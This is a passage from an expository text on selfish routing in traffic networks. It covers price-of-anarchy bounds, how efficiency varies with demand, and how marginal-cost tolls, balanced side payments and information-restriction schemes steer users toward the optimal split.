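The loss on real road networks is usually far below that bound. One reason, given by Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, is that a journey in traffic still includes the time it would take on empty roads. They redraw the short proof as a picture. On a graph of one road's cost, the overstated time (f − g)·g·b is a rectangle inside the triangle between the cost line and its equilibrium height. The rectangle fills at most half of the triangle, and the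 triangle is at most half of the road's equilibrium total. If a large part of the road's cost is fixed, the triangle is a smaller share of that total, so the possible loss is smaller.

If no road takes more than twice as long at equilibrium as when it is empty, the bound falls from 4/3 to 8/7 for linear costs and from 2.15 to 1.37 for costs of degree 4. Correa and colleagues argue that this assumption fits American cities, since a 2005 survey put the ratio of congested to free-flowing travel time at 1.75 in Los Angeles, the most congested city, and at 1.48 on average in very large urban areas. The survey supports the assumption only loosely, because the theorem requires the limit to hold on every road, and a city with an average of 1.75 probably has some roads well above 2.

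Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, for any costs that rise continuously with traffic, the equilibrium costs no more than the best routing of twice as much traffic. With linear costs, it costs no more than the best routing of 25 per cent more traffic. Pigou's network again shows that this figure can't be lowered. With demand 5/4, the best routing puts 1/2 on the congestible route and 3/4 on the other, for a total of 1, the same as the equilibrium at demand 1. So with linear costs, a planner who chose everyone's route could never carry more than 25 per cent extra traffic for the same total time.

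### The ratio as demand changes

The 4/3 bound holds at every level of demand, but a given network comes close to its own worst ratio only at some levels.

| Demand | Minutes per user, equilibrium | Minutes per user, optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 7.5 | 7.08 | 18/17 ≈ 1.06 |
| 2/3 | 10 | 8.75 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 11.67 | 15/14 ≈ 1.07 |
| 2 | 20 | 19.58 | 48/47 ≈ 1.02 |
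| 4 | 35 | 34.79 | 168/167 ≈ 1.01 |

*The running example at six levels of demand.*

Up to a demand of 1/3, H is empty both in equilibrium and in the planner's split, so nothing is lost. Between 1/3 and 2/3, the planner would use H but users don't, and the loss grows with demand. From 2/3 onwards, some users choose H by themselves, and the total loss stays at 5/6 because the formula Δc²/(4(b_H + b_L)) doesn't contain the demand. Total cost keeps growing, so the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost falls back towards 1.

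The peak falls at 2/3, the equilibrium's only break point. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini proved in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* that, for any network with one origin, one destination and linear costs, the ratio can peak only at a break point. Between break points, the equilibrium total has the form αd + βd², and the optimal total has the same form plus a constant that is zero or negative. Differentiating the ratio shows that its slope can change sign at most once on such a stretch, and only from negative to positive, so the ratio may dip there but can't peak. Checking the break points is therefore enough to find a network's worst demand.

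The ratio can have several peaks as demand grows. In the nested network with five routes described earlier, it is 1 up to a demand of 1/2, rises to 8/7 at a demand of 1, and returns to exactly 1 at 2. It then climbs to 1.26 at 4 and falls to 1 at 14, where it stays. The equilibrium is therefore optimal at a demand of 2, but at a demand of 4 about a fifth of the users' time is wasted.

With several origins and destinations, the worst case within each region of demands lies on the region's edge, as Wang and colleagues proved. They illustrate this with the three-town network described earlier, where the direct road from A to C costs 90 plus its traffic. Let 30 people go from A to B, 30 from B to C and 15 from A to C. In equilibrium, the travellers from A to C all go through B at a cost of 90 each, which is also the cost of the direct road when it is empty. The planner would put all 15 on the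 direct road. Their cost would rise to 105 each, but the other 60 travellers would save 15 each, and the total cost would fall from 4,050 to 3,375. The equilibrium total is therefore 6/5 of the optimum, the highest ratio in its region.

The theorem about peaks fails when costs curve, even on two parallel routes. If one route costs its traffic and the other costs 1 plus the square of its traffic, the only break point is at a demand of 1. The ratio falls to exactly 1 at a demand of 3, rises to about 1.013 near 16, and then declines, although the routes in use don't change at the peak. The theorem can also fail when all the costs have the same degree. *An Exact Counterexample to Affine-Like Price-of-Anarchy Shape in Quartic BPR Routing* (D'Ambrosio, 2026) gives a network in which every road's cost is a constant plus a multiple of the fourth power of its traffic. All three routes stay in use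 from demand 17 to 24, yet the ratio is higher at 21 than at either end. The difference is only about a millionth, mostly because everyone must take a road with a very large fixed cost. The example refutes the theorem for such costs but doesn't show that peaks between break points matter in practice.

The behaviour at the extremes does carry over. *When is selfish routing bad?* shows that on any fixed network with polynomial costs of any degree, the ratio tends to 1 both as traffic vanishes and as it grows without limit. The 4/3 bound is still exact at every demand, because the network can be chosen to suit the demand. For instance, Pigou's network has a ratio of 4/3 when the cost of its constant route equals the demand. In the paper's model of Sioux Falls, with roughly fourth-power costs, the equilibrium is exactly optimal up to about 37,000 trips an hour, and at the typical load of 360,000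 it is 0.5 per cent worse than the optimum.

Curved costs that are not polynomials can behave differently. One three-route network has smooth convex costs whose growth rate keeps oscillating, and its ratio stays above 1 at every demand. *On the Price of Anarchy of Highly Congested Nonatomic Network Games* (2016) gives an example with parallel routes where the ratio has no upper limit as traffic grows.

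### When users tolerate a slightly slower route

All these comparisons assume that users notice the smallest difference in cost. Drivers often don't, or they follow a navigation app whose suggested route is only nearly the fastest. Suppose users in the example accept any route that takes up to 10 per cent longer than the other. An app could then raise the share on H from 16.7 to 20.6 per cent, with H at 13.1 minutes and L at 11.9. The average falls to 12.15 minutes, which is over 40 per cent of the way from the equilibrium to the optimum. The first users to move reduce total cost the most, because total cost changes fastest far from the best split.

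The same tolerance can also make the average journey longer. If habit keeps too many people on L, the share on H can be as low as 12.7 per cent, and the average journey then takes 12.94 minutes.

On a longer journey, users who accept slightly slower routes can together save much more time than each gives up. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) joins ten copies of Pigou's network end to end. At equilibrium everyone takes the congestible road at each stage, and the journey takes 10 units of time. If instead a different tenth of the users takes the constant road at each stage, every congestible road carries nine-tenths of the traffic, and each user's journey takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1. The fastest route, which uses the congestible road at all ten stages, would take 9. Everyone's journey is therefore about 1 per cent longer than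 the fastest available, but 9 per cent shorter than at equilibrium.

Cheng and Jiang proved that a small tolerance can do little more than this. With linear costs on any network, a small tolerance of ε can lower or raise total cost by a fraction of at most about √ε, so a tolerance of 1 per cent can change it by up to about 10 per cent. On two parallel routes, the tolerance can save only a fraction of about ε.

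## Side payments that bring the equilibrium to the optimum

At the best split in the example, L takes 10 minutes and H takes 15, so everyone on H would rather be on L. A planner who can't assign routes can keep users at this split by charging them the equivalent of 5 minutes on L. Both routes then cost the equivalent of 15 minutes, and nobody gains by switching. Paying users the equivalent of 5 minutes to take H also works, as does charging 105 on L and 100 on H. Only the difference between the two payments affects which route people choose, because everyone takes one of the two routes and so faces any amount added to both.

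This assumes that everyone makes the trip and that all travellers trade money for time at the same rate. It also assumes that a traveller's choice affects others only through congestion, which is false when travellers collect information to share.

### The marginal-cost toll

The classic payment scheme charges each user for the delay they cause to others. On a route with slope b that carries y units of traffic, this marginal-cost toll is b·y. At the best split, the toll is 15 × 2/3 = 10 on L and 15 × 1/3 = 5 on H, a difference of 5.

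A user on a tolled route bears c + b·y in travel time and b·y in toll, which add up to the marginal social cost, c + 2b·y. The best split equalises marginal social costs, so the tolls make it an equilibrium, and each user's travel time and toll total 20 minutes on either route. Hoefer, Olbrich and Skopalik recall in *Taxing Subnetworks* that the same toll works on any network if the total cost on each road is a convex function of its traffic. Linear costs meet that condition. With constant costs the slopes are zero, so the tolls are zero too.

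### Half the gap

The tolls of 10 and 5 depend on the slopes and on the traffic, but the difference between them doesn't. It offsets the extra travel time on H, which at the optimum is always half the fixed-cost gap when both routes carry traffic. With y_L and y_H for the optimal traffic on the two routes, equal marginal social costs give

b_L·y_L − b_H·y_H = (c_H − c_L)/2 = Δc/2

The toll on L minus the toll on H equals half the fixed-cost gap, which does not depend on the slopes or demand. If demand doubles to 2, the tolls on L and H rise to 17.5 and 12.5. If demand stays at 1 and both slopes rise to 100, the tolls become 52.5 and 47.5, and the difference is 5 in both cases.

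When demand is below 1/3, the best split leaves H empty and the marginal-cost toll on L is less than 5. A toll of 5 still keeps everyone on L, because L then costs at most 5 minutes of travel plus 5 of toll, which is no more than the 10 minutes on an empty H. The half-gap toll is also harmless in the constant-cost benchmark, where L costs 0 and H costs 10.

The rule extends to any number of parallel routes. Hoefer and colleagues show that, at the optimum, the travel time on every route in use is half the common marginal social cost plus half the route's own fixed part. Travel times on any two of these routes therefore differ by half the gap between their fixed parts. A planner can offset these differences by setting each route's toll to half the amount by which its fixed part falls short of the largest one. With fixed parts of 0, 4 and 10 minutes, the tolls are 5, 3 and 0.

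### A payment that balances

All of the following payments produce the best split in the example, but they leave users and the planner with very different amounts of money.

| Scheme | Payment on L | Payment on H | Each user's cost, payment included | Planner's takings per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal-cost tolls | 10 | 5 | 20 | 8.33 |
| Toll on L only | 5 | 0 | 15 | 3.33 |
| Balanced side payment | 1.67 | −3.33 | 11.67 | 0 |
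| Subsidy on H only | 0 | −5 | 10 | −1.67 |

*Minutes per user at demand 1; a negative payment is money received.*

To balance the budget, what L users pay in total must equal what H users receive. If each L user pays p and each H user receives q, then (1 − x)·p = x·q, and steering requires p + q = 5. The solution is

p = x·5 and q = (1 − x)·5

At the optimal split, a third of users take H. Each L user pays the equivalent of 1.67 minutes, and each H user receives the equivalent of 3.33. Including these payments, both routes cost 11.67 minutes, compared with 12.5 at the equilibrium without payments. Without compensation, moving to the optimal split would have left each H user 2.5 minutes worse off.

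Side payments that sum to zero leave no user worse off, in general as well as in the example. In an equilibrium with payments, all users who share an origin and destination bear the same cost. Because the payments sum to zero, this cost equals the average travel time at the optimum, which can't exceed the average at the old equilibrium. Users therefore share the time saved equally, whichever route they take.

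The planner could also get the same result by charging 5 on L and dividing the revenue equally among all users. Each user then receives 3.33, so L users pay 1.67 net. The planner doesn't need to know in advance where users will settle. On a day when only a fifth of them take H, L users pay 1 net and H users receive 4, so the difference is still 5 and the planner still pays out exactly what it collects.

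Adler and Cetin (2001), in *A direct redistribution model of congestion pricing*, proposed this kind of transfer for two routes where queueing causes the delay. Money from drivers on the more desirable route goes directly to drivers on the less desirable one. In their model, the transfers lower every driver's travel cost and remove the queue, and the result is almost identical to the social optimum.

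A planner who keeps the toll revenue faces a different problem, because the tolls are then a net cost to users. *An Improved Tax Scheme for Selfish Routing* (Wang, Yeh and Chen, 2016) studies this case for parallel routes with linear costs.

### Tolls that stay right at every demand

Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini asked when a single set of tolls gives the optimum at every level of demand, with any number of origins and destinations. For linear costs, they add the tolls along each route to half the fixed parts of its roads' costs. The tolls are optimal at every demand if this sum is the same for all routes that the optimum ever uses and no smaller for the rest. The equality is also necessary. In the example, a toll of 5 on L alone meets the condition because both sums are 5.

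The simplest tolls that pass are subsidies. If the planner pays users half of the fixed part of each road they take, every sum is zero. A user on a road carrying f units of traffic then bears

c/2 + b·f = ½·(c + 2b·f)

which is exactly half the marginal social cost. Halving every cost doesn't change which route is cheapest, so users choose as if they faced the full marginal social cost, and the equilibrium is optimal. The argument works on any network and never mentions demand. In the example, the subsidy is 5 on H and nothing on L.

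A similar subsidy brings the equilibrium to the optimum for curved costs of the form c + b·f^β, as long as β is the same on every road. The marginal social cost is then c + (β + 1)·b·f^β, so the subsidy should be β/(β + 1) of the fixed cost c. This is half of c for linear costs (β = 1) and four-fifths of c for the Bureau of Public Roads formula (β = 4).

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that no other smooth, rising cost curve can guarantee such tolls, under a mild convexity condition. They consider two parallel routes with the same cost curve, except that one has an extra fixed cost. Once both are in use, additional traffic must divide between them in the same proportions at the equilibrium as at the optimum, or a toll that is right at one demand will be wrong at the next. At the equilibrium, it divides in inverse proportion to the slopes of users' own costs. At the optimum, it divides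 in inverse proportion to the slopes of marginal social cost. The two divisions agree only if the quantity

f·c″(f) / c′(f)

is the same on both routes, where c′ is the slope of the cost curve and c″ is the rate at which that slope changes. Because of the extra fixed cost, the routes carry different amounts of traffic, so the quantity must be the same at all traffic levels. Only the curves c + b·f^β have this property. For linear costs the quantity is always zero, because their slope never changes.

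A fixed toll also cannot work at every demand when the routes' costs grow with different powers of traffic. Suppose one route has a cost equal to its traffic and the other has a cost of 1 plus the square of its traffic. If the optimum puts traffic z on the second route, the toll on the first that brings the equilibrium to the optimum is (1 − z²)/2. This toll is 1/2 when the second route comes into use and falls to zero when total demand reaches 3. At higher demands the planner would have to subsidise the first route or put the toll on the second.

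### A toll set for the wrong demand

Suppose that the planner in the example expects a demand of only 1/4. The best plan leaves H empty, so the marginal-cost toll is 15 × 1/4 = 3.75 on L and nothing on H. If demand turns out to be 1, users settle where

15(1 − x) + 3.75 = 10 + 15x

which gives a share of 7/24 on H instead of 1/3. The average journey takes 11.72 minutes, compared with 11.67 at the optimum and 12.5 without a toll.

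The mistake is cheap because the loss grows with the square of the error. If t is the toll on L minus the toll on H, and both routes carry traffic, the loss compared with the best split is

(Δc/2 − t)² / (b_H + b_L)

A toll at three-quarters of the optimal size leaves a sixteenth of the loss. Any toll t between zero and the full gap, here 10 minutes, is better than no toll. When t equals the gap, half the users take H and the loss returns to its no-toll level of 0.83 minutes. A larger toll increases the loss above that level.

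Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues make the same point with Pigou's network. A planner who expects a demand of 1/4 charges 1/4 on the congestible route. If demand is instead 1, three-quarters of users take that route and the average cost is 13/16, against 3/4 at the optimum. A toll of 1/2 gives the optimum at every demand, because it diverts nobody when demand is below 1/2 and holds traffic on the congestible route at 1/2 when demand is higher.

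With two routes and linear costs, overestimating demand does no harm, because once the expected optimum uses both routes, the planner sets the half-gap toll difference, which is also right for lower demands. In larger networks, overestimating can do harm. In Braess's network, which has a shortcut between two routes, tolls set for heavy traffic can keep users off the shortcut when traffic is light and the shortcut is the quickest way, so journeys take longer than they would without tolls.

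### What the planner has to know

| Scheme | Slopes | Fixed parts | Demand | Live measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal-cost toll, fixed in advance | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Marginal-cost toll that follows traffic | yes | no | no | traffic counts |
| Toll equal to the current delay | no | yes | no | travel times |
| Half-gap toll or subsidy | no | yes | no | none |

*Information needed to reach the optimum when costs are linear.*

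The planner can let the marginal-cost toll vary instead of fixing it in advance, charging each road's slope times its current traffic. *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games* (Brown and Marden, 2017) treats the toll this way for parallel routes with linear costs. In the example, the toll would be 3.75 on L at a demand of 1/4, and 10 on L and 5 on H at a demand of 1. Each road's toll depends only on that road, so the planner needs no forecast and no map. But the toll doubles the slope of the cost that users face. Under the daily switching rule described earlier, where a fixed fraction of users move for each minute of difference, this halves the largest fraction that still converges, from one in fifteen to one in thirty. A fixed toll leaves that limit unchanged.

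A planner who doesn't know the slopes can set tolls from travel times instead. *Real-time Adaptive Tolling Scheme for Optimized Social Welfare in Traffic Networks* (Sharon, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) introduced Delta-tolling, which charges in proportion to the difference between a road's current travel time and its travel time when empty. The paper shows that this equals marginal-cost tolling under certain assumptions. With linear costs, the difference is b·f, which is also the marginal-cost toll. At the best split, it is 10 minutes on L and 5 minutes on H.

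The half-gap toll needs the least information, since a planner can measure a road's fixed travel time by driving it when it is empty. But the toll relies on costs being linear. If they follow the fourth-power formula, a 10-minute gap in fixed times requires a toll difference of 8 minutes, not 5.

Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, write that no fixed tolls can guarantee the optimum unless the planner knows the network, the demand and the users' sensitivity to tolls. They consider nonnegative tolls on roads whose cost curves can take many shapes. With linear costs and subsidies, the planner needs to know much less. Paying users half of the fixed part of each road's cost brings the equilibrium to the optimum, and the planner can do this without knowing the demand or the network, but must still know the exchange rate between money and minutes.

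### Errors in the toll

If the planner gets that exchange rate wrong, every marginal-cost toll is off by the same factor. *Marginal Cost Pricing with a Fixed Error Factor in Traffic Networks* (Sharon, Boyles and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the factor is between 0 and 1, total travel time is never higher than with no tolls. As the factor rises, total time never increases until the factor reaches 1, and never decreases after that. A planner can start with low tolls and raise them until journeys stop getting quicker, without the risk of stopping at a false optimum.

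Charging too much can make the outcome arbitrarily bad. In one example, one road's travel time equals its traffic and the other's is a large constant. The marginal-cost toll on the slow road is always zero because its travel time doesn't depend on traffic, so multiplying the tolls by a large enough factor moves nearly everyone onto it. The running example shows a milder version at a demand of 1/3, where the optimum sends everyone along L, which takes 5 minutes. An extreme multiple of the toll would divide users almost evenly and raise the average to about 7.5 minutes.

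At a demand of 1, however, the share on H stays below one half and the average stays below the 12.5 minutes of the untolled equilibrium, no matter how large a multiple of the toll is charged. Brown and Marden proved that no multiple does harm on any number of parallel routes with linear costs, provided that every route carries some traffic without tolls and that the untolled equilibrium isn't already optimal. Overcharging can do harm when it moves users onto routes that they had good reason to leave empty.

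An error in the toll on just one road directly changes the difference in cost between routes. If two routes are identical, equal tolls keep traffic evenly split, and any error in just one of the tolls makes the average journey longer.

Bhaskar and others, cited by Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, showed that a planner who knows none of the cost functions can still reach a given target split by trying out tolls and watching where traffic settles. The number of trials grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

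### When people can stay at home

The level of the tolls matters once the number of travellers can change. Bernstein and El Sanhouri (1994), in *Congestion Pricing with an Untolled Alternative*, studied two routes with linear costs and commuters who can also choose another means of transport. They were responding to American proposals to toll one road and leave a free alternative, which planners expected the public to accept more readily. If the number of drivers is fixed, the optimum can be reached even with one road free. They proved that when the number varies, a toll on one route can't make both the split between routes and the number of drivers optimal.

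The running example shows why. Suppose that the trip is worth 40 − 20d minutes to the least keen traveller when d people travel. With the traffic optimally split, one more traveller adds 15d + 5 minutes to everyone's total, so the best value of d is 1, where both amounts are 20. Marginal-cost tolls make each person bear that added amount, so the right number travel. With a toll of 5 on L alone, the trip costs only 15 minutes at d = 1, so d grows to 1.18. The balanced side payment lowers the cost of the trip below its level without payments, which moves d further from the optimum, from 1.27 to 1.30.

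With a single road, there are no toll differences between routes to adjust, so only the level of the toll matters. In an example in *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026), the road's cost equals its traffic and users value the trip differently. If they are charged the marginal social cost, exactly the third who value the trip most use the road, which is the optimum. But if everyone values the trip at 2 or more and the road never costs more than 1, everyone should travel and no toll is needed.

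### Roads without tolls and tolls below zero

Sometimes a planner can toll only some of the routes. If only L can be tolled, a charge of 5 is enough to reach the optimum. If only H can be tolled, any charge moves traffic further from the optimum, so the planner needs to subsidize H instead.

With three routes, the average journey can get longer and then shorter again as a single toll rises. Hoefer and colleagues give an example, scaled here to a fixed cost of 10, in which two routes each have a cost equal to their traffic and a third has a cost of 10 plus its traffic. Only one of the first two can have a toll. At a demand of about 18.7, a small toll pushes users onto the identical free route, which makes the average journey longer. Once the toll passes 1.34, some users move to the third route, which had been underused, and the average starts to fall. A toll of 2.5 brings the average back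 to exactly its value without a toll, and no other toll makes it lower. They also found an efficient way to compute the best tolls for parallel routes with linear costs. For general networks, they proved that the problem is NP-hard even with only two pairs of origins and destinations, so probably no efficient method exists.

According to *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (2021), when payments are capped and all users are alike, subsidies steer traffic at least as well as tolls in any congestion game, and often better. But subsidies cost the planner money, so a planner would usually prefer tolls that are never negative.

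On two routes, adding 5 to both payments turns a subsidy on H into a toll on L. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues extended this method to any network in which a traveller can never return to the same junction. The planner lists the junctions so that every road leads to a later one, then adds a charge to each road's payment in proportion to the number of places the road moves a traveller along the list. All routes between the same two points move a traveller the same number of places, so the added charges don't affect anyone's choice of route. If the charges are large enough, no payment is negative.

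The trick can fail if the network contains a loop. In one example, travellers go from an origin to a destination through junction u, junction v or both, and a one-way road runs in each direction between u and v. At low demand the best plan sends people from v to u, and at high demand it sends some from u to v. Tolls that are optimal at every demand must add up to −1.5 on these two roads, so at least one of them has to be a subsidy. The planner can still avoid a loss by adding the same fixed charge to every road out of the origin. All travellers must pay it, so it changes nobody's route.

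## Side payments when travellers also collect shared information

The payments described so far correct only for the delay that users impose on each other. Users can also help each other. In the app that Li and colleagues model, people on one route benefit from what people on the other route find. An appendix to their 2016 paper extends the model from constant costs to linear ones. The 2017 journal version has the same title and main results.

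### What the users collect

Suppose each route holds a fixed number of pieces of information, such as shop promotions or air-quality readings. Each user picks up a few at random, and the app shows everyone all the pieces collected. Two users on the same route may find the same piece, but users on different routes never do. A given number of users therefore finds the most distinct pieces when they split evenly across the routes.

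Suppose each of two routes holds 100 pieces of information and each user picks up one at random. If 100 users all take the same route, they find about 63 different pieces, and if 50 take each route, they find about 79. The gain from splitting up depends on the number of users. Ten users find between nine and ten pieces on average either way. A thousand users on one route find nearly all of its pieces, and moving only 100 of them to the other route would add about 63 more.

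The results don't depend on this particular formula. They require the amount of information collected on a route to increase with the number of users, with each additional user adding less than the one before, and this relationship to be the same on both routes.

A user's payoff is the value of all the shared information minus the cost of the trip. Each user's own finds are a negligible part of the total, so users ignore them when choosing a route, just as they ignore the delay they cause. For the running example, let the information be worth

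V(x) = 20·(1/2 + x(1 − x))

minutes to each user when a share x takes H. That is 10 minutes if everyone takes the same route and 15 if they divide evenly. This curve arises if a share x of users on a route finds x − x²/2 units of information and each unit is worth 20 minutes.

### Constant costs no longer give the best result

Let L cost 0 minutes and H cost 10, whatever the traffic. Everyone sees the same information whichever route they take, so everyone takes L. Welfare, meaning the average payoff per user, is then 10 minutes. If a share x took H instead, welfare would be

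10 + 20x(1 − x) − 10x = 10 + 10x − 20x²

which is highest at x = 1/4, where it is 11.25.

The marginal information gain is the rate at which V rises as users move from L to H. In the example it is 20(1 − 2x). When the first user moves, the gain is 20 minutes in total across all users, twice the 10 minutes that the longer trip adds for that user. When a quarter of users are on H, the gain has fallen to 10 minutes, equal to the added travel time, and further moves would lower welfare.

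Welfare at equilibrium here is 8/9 of welfare at the optimum. Li and colleagues proved that this ratio can never fall below 1/2. At equilibrium nobody has any travel cost, and users share what the whole crowd finds on one route. Any other split yields at most what the whole crowd would find on each of the two routes, which is twice as much, and travel costs can only reduce welfare.

The ratio of equilibrium welfare to optimal welfare can be arbitrarily close to 1/2. Suppose half the users can collect all the information on a route. Sending the other half to H then doubles the information collected, which nearly doubles welfare if H costs almost the same as L. But all users take L, however small the cost difference. With K parallel routes, the ratio can fall to 1/K because users still take only the cheapest one.

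### A payment that holds users at the best split

For a quarter of users to take H, the payments must favour H users over L users by 10 minutes. To balance the budget, each L user pays 2.5 minutes and each H user receives 7.5. Every user then has a net cost of 2.5 minutes and information worth 13.75, for a payoff of 11.25.

A fixed toll on L, with the revenue shared equally, was enough with linear costs but doesn't work with constant costs. A fixed payment difference of exactly 10 makes the two routes equally good at every split, so nothing brings users to one quarter or keeps them there. A difference of 10.1 would draw everyone onto H, and 9.9 would draw nobody.

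Li and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the payment depend on the split. If x* is the share on H that the planner wants and c_H is the cost of H, each L user pays

g(x) = x*·c_H·(1 − x)/(1 − x*)

when the actual share is x, and the H users divide the proceeds equally. In the example, g(x) is 10/3 times the share of users on L.

| Share on H | Each L user pays | Each H user receives | Advantage of H in payments |
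|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.67 | 10.67 | 13.33 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 7.50 | 10.00 |
| 0.30 | 2.33 | 5.44 | 7.78 |

*The payment function in the constant-cost example, in minutes.*

If too few users take H, its advantage in payments outweighs the 10 minutes they lose by taking it, so more users move to H. If too many take H, the advantage is too small to make up for the lost time, and users move back. The equilibrium is therefore stable.

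Most of this correction comes from dividing a sum of money among the H users, so each receives more when fewer people are on H. A constant charge of 2.5 minutes on L, paid to H users, would also be stable, since the advantage of H would then be 2.5/x. Both versions lead to very large payments per user when H is nearly empty. With one user in a hundred on H, each of them would receive the equivalent of 327 minutes under the formula, so a real platform would probably need a cap.

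For three routes, Li and colleagues give payment functions that make the best split the only equilibrium and prove that users converge to it from any starting split.

### Users who value the information little

If all users value the information equally, everyone joins the scheme, so side payments achieve the full optimum. As before, balanced payments give every user the same result, which here is the average welfare at the optimum. This is at least the welfare with everyone on L, which is never negative because L has zero cost.

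When users value information differently, some may leave the scheme. Suppose a unit of information is worth 2 minutes to half of the users and 38 minutes to the other half. The average is still 20, so the best split is still one quarter on H. At that split the app holds 11/16 of a unit, which is worth about 1.4 minutes to a low-value user. The net cost of the scheme is 2.5 minutes, so low-value users would do better to stay out. The planner can't give them a discount because it doesn't know who they are, and anyone could claim to be one.

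The planner can respond by aiming for a smaller share on H, which lowers the payment until low-value users are willing to stay. In the example, the largest share that keeps them is 12.1 per cent, which gives welfare of 10.92. Alternatively, the planner can let them leave and choose the best split for the remaining half, but welfare is then only 7.13, counting those who left as zero. Keeping everyone is better here, and loses only 3 per cent of the optimal welfare.

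In the worst case, keeping the low-value users and letting them go both lose half of the optimum, so side payments do no better than having no scheme. This happens when half the crowd is enough to find everything on a route, H costs very little more than L, and low-value users value the information at almost nothing. These users won't accept even a tiny charge, so keeping them means charging nothing, and everyone stays on L. If they leave, the remaining half of the crowd can collect only one route's worth of information, however it divides between the routes.

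This worst case occurs only when the information curve rises steadily and then stops rising at exactly half the crowd. In Li and colleagues' simulations with the random-discovery formula, side payments always reached at least 70 per cent of the optimum.

### Hiding information from L users

Side payments need a billing system, which many apps lack. Li and colleagues propose an alternative called content restriction, in which the app shows L users only a fraction a of the information. An H user then gains (1 − a)·V(x) from seeing all the information. If both routes are in use, this gain must equal the extra cost of H.

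Shared information changes which splits of users are stable. If fewer than half the users are on H and one of them leaves, the total information falls, so full access is worth less and others leave too. If more than half are on H, a user who leaves makes the split more even, which increases the information and makes full access more attractive. With equal users, only splits with more than half on H are stable, and the planner does best with just over half there.

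Hiding information is wasteful, because L users lose value that nobody else gains. Suppose H takes only 2 minutes longer than L in the example. The app hides about 13 per cent of the information from L users, users divide almost evenly, and each has a payoff of about 13 minutes, compared with 10 without any scheme and 14.05 at the optimum. With the original gap of 10 minutes, the app would have to hide two-thirds of the information, and payoffs would fall to 5. Hiding information is worthwhile in this example only when the gap is below 5 minutes.

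Differences between users make information restriction more effective but side payments less effective. High-value users lose more when the app hides a given fraction of the information, so a mild restriction is enough to make them switch routes, and low-value users never have a reason to leave. In the simulations, restriction beat side payments only when users differed widely and the cost of H was only slightly higher than that of L. The worst case for restriction is also 1/2.

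Li and colleagues also combine hiding information with side payments. The app hides some information from L users and charges them. It can charge less because hiding information also moves some users, so more low-value users stay. Li and colleagues prove that the combined scheme always reaches at least 0.7 of the optimum. It does well in the case where side payments alone do worst, because hiding a small part of the information moves enough high-value users, and low-value users hardly care what the app hides.

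### Linear costs

Now restore the linear costs, with L at 15(1 − x) minutes and H at 10 + 15x. The information is still the same for everyone, so it has no effect on where users settle. A sixth of them take H, as before. But the best split changes. Welfare is

V(x) − (30x² − 20x + 15) = −5 + 40x − 50x²

which is highest at x = 2/5. Without the information the best share was 1/3, and the planner now sends more users to H because they also collect more there.

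At this split L takes 9 minutes and H takes 16, so the payments must make up a difference of 7. If the budget balances, each L user pays 2.8 and each H user receives 4.2. The half-gap rule from the previous section would give a difference of only 5.

The 7 is the total gain to other people when one user moves from L to H at the best split. The move saves the remaining L users 15 × 3/5 = 9 minutes in total, delays the H users by 15 × 2/5 = 6 minutes in total, and adds information worth 4 minutes to everyone combined. The net gain is 9 − 6 + 4 = 7 minutes, which equals the mover's loss.

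The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let D be the travel cost of H minus that of L at the best split, which is also the payment difference that holds users there. Then

D = Δc + b_H·x − b_L·(1 − x)

The delay that a mover saves others, on balance, is b_L·(1 − x) − b_H·x, which equals Δc − D. Write V′ for the marginal information gain at the best split. If the best split uses both routes, one more move must leave welfare unchanged, so the mover's loss equals what the others gain:

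D = (Δc − D) + V′

and therefore

D = (Δc + V′)/2

The payment difference is half the sum of the fixed-cost gap Δc and the marginal information gain V′. In the example, this is (10 + 4)/2 = 7. Without the information, V′ is zero and the payment difference is half the gap. With constant costs, V′ equals Δc at the optimum, so the payment difference is the whole gap.

| Slope of both routes | Share on H, equilibrium | Share on H, optimum | Payment difference |
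|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.33 | 8.33 |
| 15 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 7 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 5.45 |

*The example with shared information and a fixed-cost gap of 10 minutes.*

As the slope grows, the payment difference falls from the whole gap towards half of it. Steep costs already favour a nearly even split of users, and moving users when the split is nearly even adds little information.

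A planner therefore needs to know more than in the game without information. The slopes and the demand now matter because the marginal information gain depends on the best split. The planner must also know how much users value the information.

Linear costs make the payment easier to run in one respect, because a fixed difference of 7 is now enough to hold the split at 2/5. As users move to H, it becomes slower and L becomes quicker. Li and colleagues still use a payment that varies with the split. Near the optimum, it roughly doubles how fast the advantage of one route changes as users switch. Under the daily switching rule described earlier, the split then settles only if at most about one in thirty users switch per minute of difference between the routes, compared with one in fifteen under the fixed payment.

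### Seven ranges of the fixed-cost gap

In their appendix, Li and colleagues divide the values of Δc into seven ranges, according to which routes carry traffic at the equilibrium and at the optimum. Let s be the marginal information gain when everyone is on L, which is 20 in the example. By symmetry, the gain is −s when everyone is on H. Let Δã be the one intermediate value of Δc at which the equilibrium is already optimal.

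| Fixed-cost gap Δc | In the example | Share on H, equilibrium | Share on H, optimum | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most −s − 2b_H | at most −50 | 1 | 1 | nobody |
| above that, up to −b_H | −50 to −15 | 1 | 1/2 − Δc/100 | H users |
| between −b_H and Δã | −15 to 0 | 1/2 − Δc/30 | 1/2 − Δc/100 | H users |
| equal to Δã | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | nobody |
| between Δã and b_L | 0 to 15 | 1/2 − Δc/30 | 1/2 − Δc/100 | L users |
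| from b_L to s + 2b_L | 15 to 50 | 0 | 1/2 − Δc/100 | L users |
| at least s + 2b_L | at least 50 | 0 | 0 | nobody |

*The first column is general; the shares are those of the example, where both slopes are 15.*

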